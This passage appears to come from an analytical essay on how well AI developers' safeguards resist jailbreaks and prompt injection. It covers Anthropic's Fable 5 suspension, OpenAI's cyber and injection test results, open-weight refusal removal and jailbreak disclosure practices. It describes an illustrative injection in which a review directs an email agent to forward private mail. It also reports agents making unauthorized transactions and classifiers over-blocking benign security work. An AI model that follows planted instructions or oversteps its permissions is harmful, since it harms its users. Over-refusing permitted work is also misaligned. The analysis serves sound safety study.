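One test used a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Those models were bound to do badly on it, as OpenAI acknowledged, so the test exaggerates the progress between generations. To check that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's patterns, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

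In OpenAI's other test, attackers adapt over several turns, which addresses the main objection to fixed lists. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 did, so the gain does not seem to have come from refusing more requests overall. On cyber jailbreaks alone, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are all the company's own measurements. If outside testers confirm them, they will show that refusal training, which failed so easily in 2024, can also improve a great deal with new techniques and more effort.

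### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these gains belong to closed models. AISI found that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals. They can also switch off any separate monitoring system, and the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people already have. AISI broke open-weight models about as quickly as it broke poorly defended closed ones. Closed models also become more exposed when a company lets customers train them further or use them without some of the safeguards.

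FAR.AI's own methods show how little protection an open model offers. Its researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of the hundreds of harmful requests they needed for the leaderboard. The jailbroken copy then answered the requests so that the researchers could list what a harmful answer would contain. They used open-weight models to rate the draft requests because closed models frequently refused.

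One F5 (2026) edition reported that an open-weight model from NVIDIA had reached the upper ranks of its security index for the first time. Such a score applies only to the model as published, before anyone has trained it to stop refusing.

AISI saw early evidence that filtering the training data, as the Astral Codex Ten reader had suggested in 2022, can keep a model from learning dangerous skills. Filtering might protect a model even after release, but AISI was unsure how precisely developers could target the method.

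The difference in access limits what a closed developer's spending can achieve. Using outside data, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company that makes its newest model very hard to jailbreak may therefore keep a dangerous ability from most people for less than a year, until an open model has it. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and regards it as useful because it gives governments and other defenders time to prepare.

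## Cyber misuse and prompt injection, where developers had strong reasons to succeed

If developers tolerated jailbreaks only because they had little to lose, safeguards should hold where a failure would seriously harm the developer. By 2026, cyber misuse and prompt injection were two such cases. Anthropic's best public model was off the market for 19 days because of a cyber jailbreak. Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, makes AI products act against paying customers.

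### The suspension of Fable 5

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Anthropic employees, AISI, the US government and several private firms then spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards (making authorized attempts to defeat them) without finding a universal jailbreak.

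Anthropic released the model on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Thursday, Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had told senior US officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards, according to *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express digest of reporting by several American outlets. On Friday evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

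There are conflicting accounts of the hours before the order. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to remove it and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used Amazon's technique, though the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company. Even if the suspicion was right, its importance depended on how much help the technique provided.

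Anthropic tested how much help that was and found that three other models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write one exploit demonstration, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier against the technique. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon described, not to versions that an attacker might rework. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

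### What the safety margin does

In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It tries to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, which may be a crime or routine work depending on who authorized it. It tries to allow benign work, such as debugging and log analysis. Low-risk dual-use requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders, but Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block a large fraction of them. Those requests, together with some benign ones that are also blocked, make up the safety margin.

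The margin helps against jailbreaks because a disguise has to hide more of a request's danger to get through. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, a seriously harmful request scores 80, and a clever disguise lowers the score by 30. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, the disguised request scores 50 and passes. If it blocks everything above 20, the disguised request fails, and the same trick works only on requests that score 50 or less without it, most of which would do little damage. But the lower threshold also blocks every undisguised request scoring between 20 and 60, and many of those come from people with legitimate purposes.

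Part of Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's automated cyber test may therefore come from the wider margin, though nobody outside the company can say how much. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad. It made a similar choice in biology, where it blocked almost everything at launch.

Cybersecurity also lacks a stable line between what to block and what to allow. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to repair them, but not flaws that only top experts would notice. A request to review code looks the same in both cases, and often nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until the model has found it. The line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Spending more on classifiers helps only partly, because the right answer depends on facts that aren't in the request.

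### Whether the defense failed

The draft severity scale that Anthropic wrote with Amazon and others rates a jailbreak 0, the lowest level, if it gets an attacker no further than existing tools would. Each higher level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader may raise a level for reasons the scale's four criteria miss, but may not lower it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably rank at that bottom level, since weaker models did the same work. The government had treated it as grounds for withdrawing a product. Katie Moussouris, who had read the report at Anthropic's request, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's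 testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic published this summary of CAISI's view on the day the controls ended, when both sides had reason to call the matter settled.

Schneier wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which is hard to deny if the restriction covers everything Anthropic had set its classifiers to block. The company had doubled its staff, widened the margin and tested for thousands of hours, yet Amazon's researchers got through within about two days of the release, unless they had access earlier. But no one had shown that the defense failed at the narrower goal of keeping Mythos 5's attack skills away from the public. The investment seems to have protected against the worst jailbreaks much more than against small ones.

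Anthropic does not expect even the first kind of protection to last. On June 12, it wrote that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually and that perfect resistance did not seem possible at present for any developer. By June 30, it no longer limited the claim to the present and called full robustness "probably impossible". Anthropic benefits if officials believe this, because they then cannot treat every bypass as a reason for a recall. However, Anthropic says it gave the same warning at launch, before the dispute began.

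The suspension also increased the harm a jailbreak could do to a developer, but that does not clearly reward better defenses. A company that fears losing its product over a minor bypass can protect itself fastest by blocking more requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic did roughly that in June, when it trained a classifier to block behavior it considered routine defensive work.

### Tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards

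OpenAI has had less success than Anthropic in preventing universal cyber jailbreaks. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.5 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its strongest set of safeguards. Davies's team at AISI got through the cyber safeguards in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterward, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

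For the next generation, OpenAI used much more computing to search for such attacks itself. Its *GPT-5.6* system card reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size but far more than anyone had spent on the academic defenses described earlier.

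AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of the same system card by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit and did not seem to reduce the model's skill at them. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported.

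Six hours of an expert's time costs $900 at the rate assumed earlier, so the defender spent over a thousand times as much as one skilled search might cost. Anderson's imaginary defender, Brian, was in a similar position. However, the comparison makes attacks look easier than they would be for an outsider, because AISI's testers had the company's cooperation and did not risk a ban. OpenAI's spending may also have removed the easy attacks, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

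OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, seven months after it had done so for biology. If cyber safeguards improve on the same schedule as biology safeguards, six hours may be an early result.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides some support for that. OpenAI judged it the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. By OpenAI's measure, the model itself refuses far more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

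OpenAI also used safeguards beyond the model's refusals. It applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, monitors those users across conversations, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It also warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. So some of the protection comes from refusing more people, as it did with Fable 5, although the improvement in the model's own refusals appears to be real.

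### Reporting a jailbreak

The way companies handle reports of jailbreaks is better evidence of underinvestment than anything in the record of attacks. A developer needs no new science to set up an inbox for reports, read them and publish how it judges severity, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that most leading developers did not do this.

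Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, where researchers can't describe a method and aren't guaranteed a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

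OpenAI and Anthropic run programs for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement before taking part. Anthropic's nondisclosure terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher whose technique works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Someone who won't sign has no safe way to report a jailbreak, because criminals could use a public post.

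The companies then grade the reports themselves, usually by rules that outsiders can't see. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to grade a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested that companies may also fear lawsuits, because acknowledging a dangerous flaw in writing could later help someone prove negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better access. But the exclusions and the terms of the agreements are public, and companies could easily have corrected the description if it was wrong.

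Google's defense is that these problems take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks from its first reward program. Even if this is true, it explains why a company might be slow to fix a jailbreak, but not why it would rather not hear about one. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, which suggests companies can fix at least some jailbreaks quickly.

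Anthropic now has an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5, which it created after the government suspended the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Its program for biological and chemical weapons remains closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, not the size of the danger, explains the difference. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons, because nobody can take back a published recipe, while a software company can repair a published flaw. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not concealing that a jailbreak existed or when the company fixed it.

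The Amazon case shows what can happen without an agreed procedure. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, while the Miami Herald (2026) says Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on the day of the suspension. Officials had no shared scale for judging the finding. In conventional software, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports since 1988, passed them to every affected company and held back publication until there was a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI, funded partly by the developers.

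### Prompt injection and the sale of agents

Suppose the library from the earlier examples lets its chatbot read and send email on a reader's behalf. A stranger posts a book review containing a sentence that tells any AI system to forward the reader's messages to the stranger. The reader asks the chatbot to summarize the reviews, and the chatbot follows both the reader's instruction and the stranger's. Nobody has asked for anything the developer trained the chatbot to refuse, and the attack harms the person using the product.

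Prompt injection matters commercially because developers want to sell agents that browse the web, write code, handle email and spend money for their users. Agents are useful because they can access private accounts and read material from strangers, and prompt injection exploits that combination. The harm falls on paying customers, unlike the harm from a scammer's jailbroken chatbot, so developers have a direct reason to prevent it. That incentive would be stronger if customers could easily compare how well agents resist attack before buying. OpenAI's rewards are consistent with this, since its safety program pays for reports of reliable prompt injection but not of ordinary jailbreaks.

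Developers have also had plenty of time to work on prompt injection. A researcher reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Willison popularized the term that September. In December 2024, journalists found that hidden text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool give a favorable summary of a product with bad reviews.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it might never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the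 user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and it has only learned to give some parts more authority than others. The Centre advised companies to concentrate on making attacks less likely and less damaging.

OpenAI benefits if customers expect some failures because it sells agents, but the center has no product to sell. The problem the center describes would remain however much a developer spent, as long as models process instructions and data as one stream. Neither statement proves that the difficulty is intrinsic, and a different design might separate instructions from data.

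### How often injections work

OpenAI's latest figures show fast progress. The OpenAI system card for Astra reports that the model resisted 99.79% of the company's automated injection attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the same general kind, so the test resembled its training.

Gray Swan, the company that had run a public contest with AISI, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks chosen from its own competitions in 2026. The attacks were meant to make agents steal or destroy data, take over systems or spend money without permission. Within 15 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is about a threefold improvement, much smaller than in OpenAI's own test. Because people had written these attacks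 against earlier models, an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. The true figure for 100 attempts is probably lower, because some scenarios are likely to be much weaker than others and the rest may never fail. But even 0.6% is worrying for a product used at scale. If an attacker hid one such instruction in a page that 100,000 agents read, nearly 600 of them would follow it.

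In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board with planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the change between generations is large. OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to injection to more training against automated attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% was therefore well above what OpenAI could achieve a few months later, even though the company had known about the problem for four years and had strong commercial reasons to fix it.

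### How far prompt injection resembles a jailbreak

Prompt injection is much like jailbreaking. In both, attackers search for text that makes the model break a rule it has learned, and they can revise attempts that are blocked. Developers also train models against both with automated attackers. Evidence that money and better methods reduce prompt injection without ending it is therefore relevant to jailbreaks, and it fits the weak form of the difficulty explanation.

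The rule a model should follow is easier to state for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A model that gets a question about viruses has to guess whether the user is a nurse or a terrorist, but a stranger's web page never has the authority to direct somebody else's agent. A developer can therefore train an agent to ignore such instructions without refusing many legitimate requests. Some cases remain unclear, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says or to follow the setup instructions on a website. Even so, the same effort may achieve less against jailbreaks in dual-use subjects than it has against injection.

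Other differences favor the attacker. A developer can ban an account that keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but an injected instruction arrives through the victim's account, and the attacker may have no account that the developer could link to it. He can also practice on an agent he controls before planting the text.

Developers have a defense against injection that they lack against most jailbreaks, because the damage happens when the agent acts, not when the user reads an answer. The software around the agent can refuse to send money without the user's approval, whatever the model outputs. OpenAI also gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% in a test of unintended actions during office tasks, which OpenAI had made deliberately difficult with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The policy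 depends on the model following it, unlike a check built into the payment system. Such checks could make injection tolerable without making models robust, but an agent that keeps asking for permission is less useful to customers who bought it to avoid doing the work themselves.
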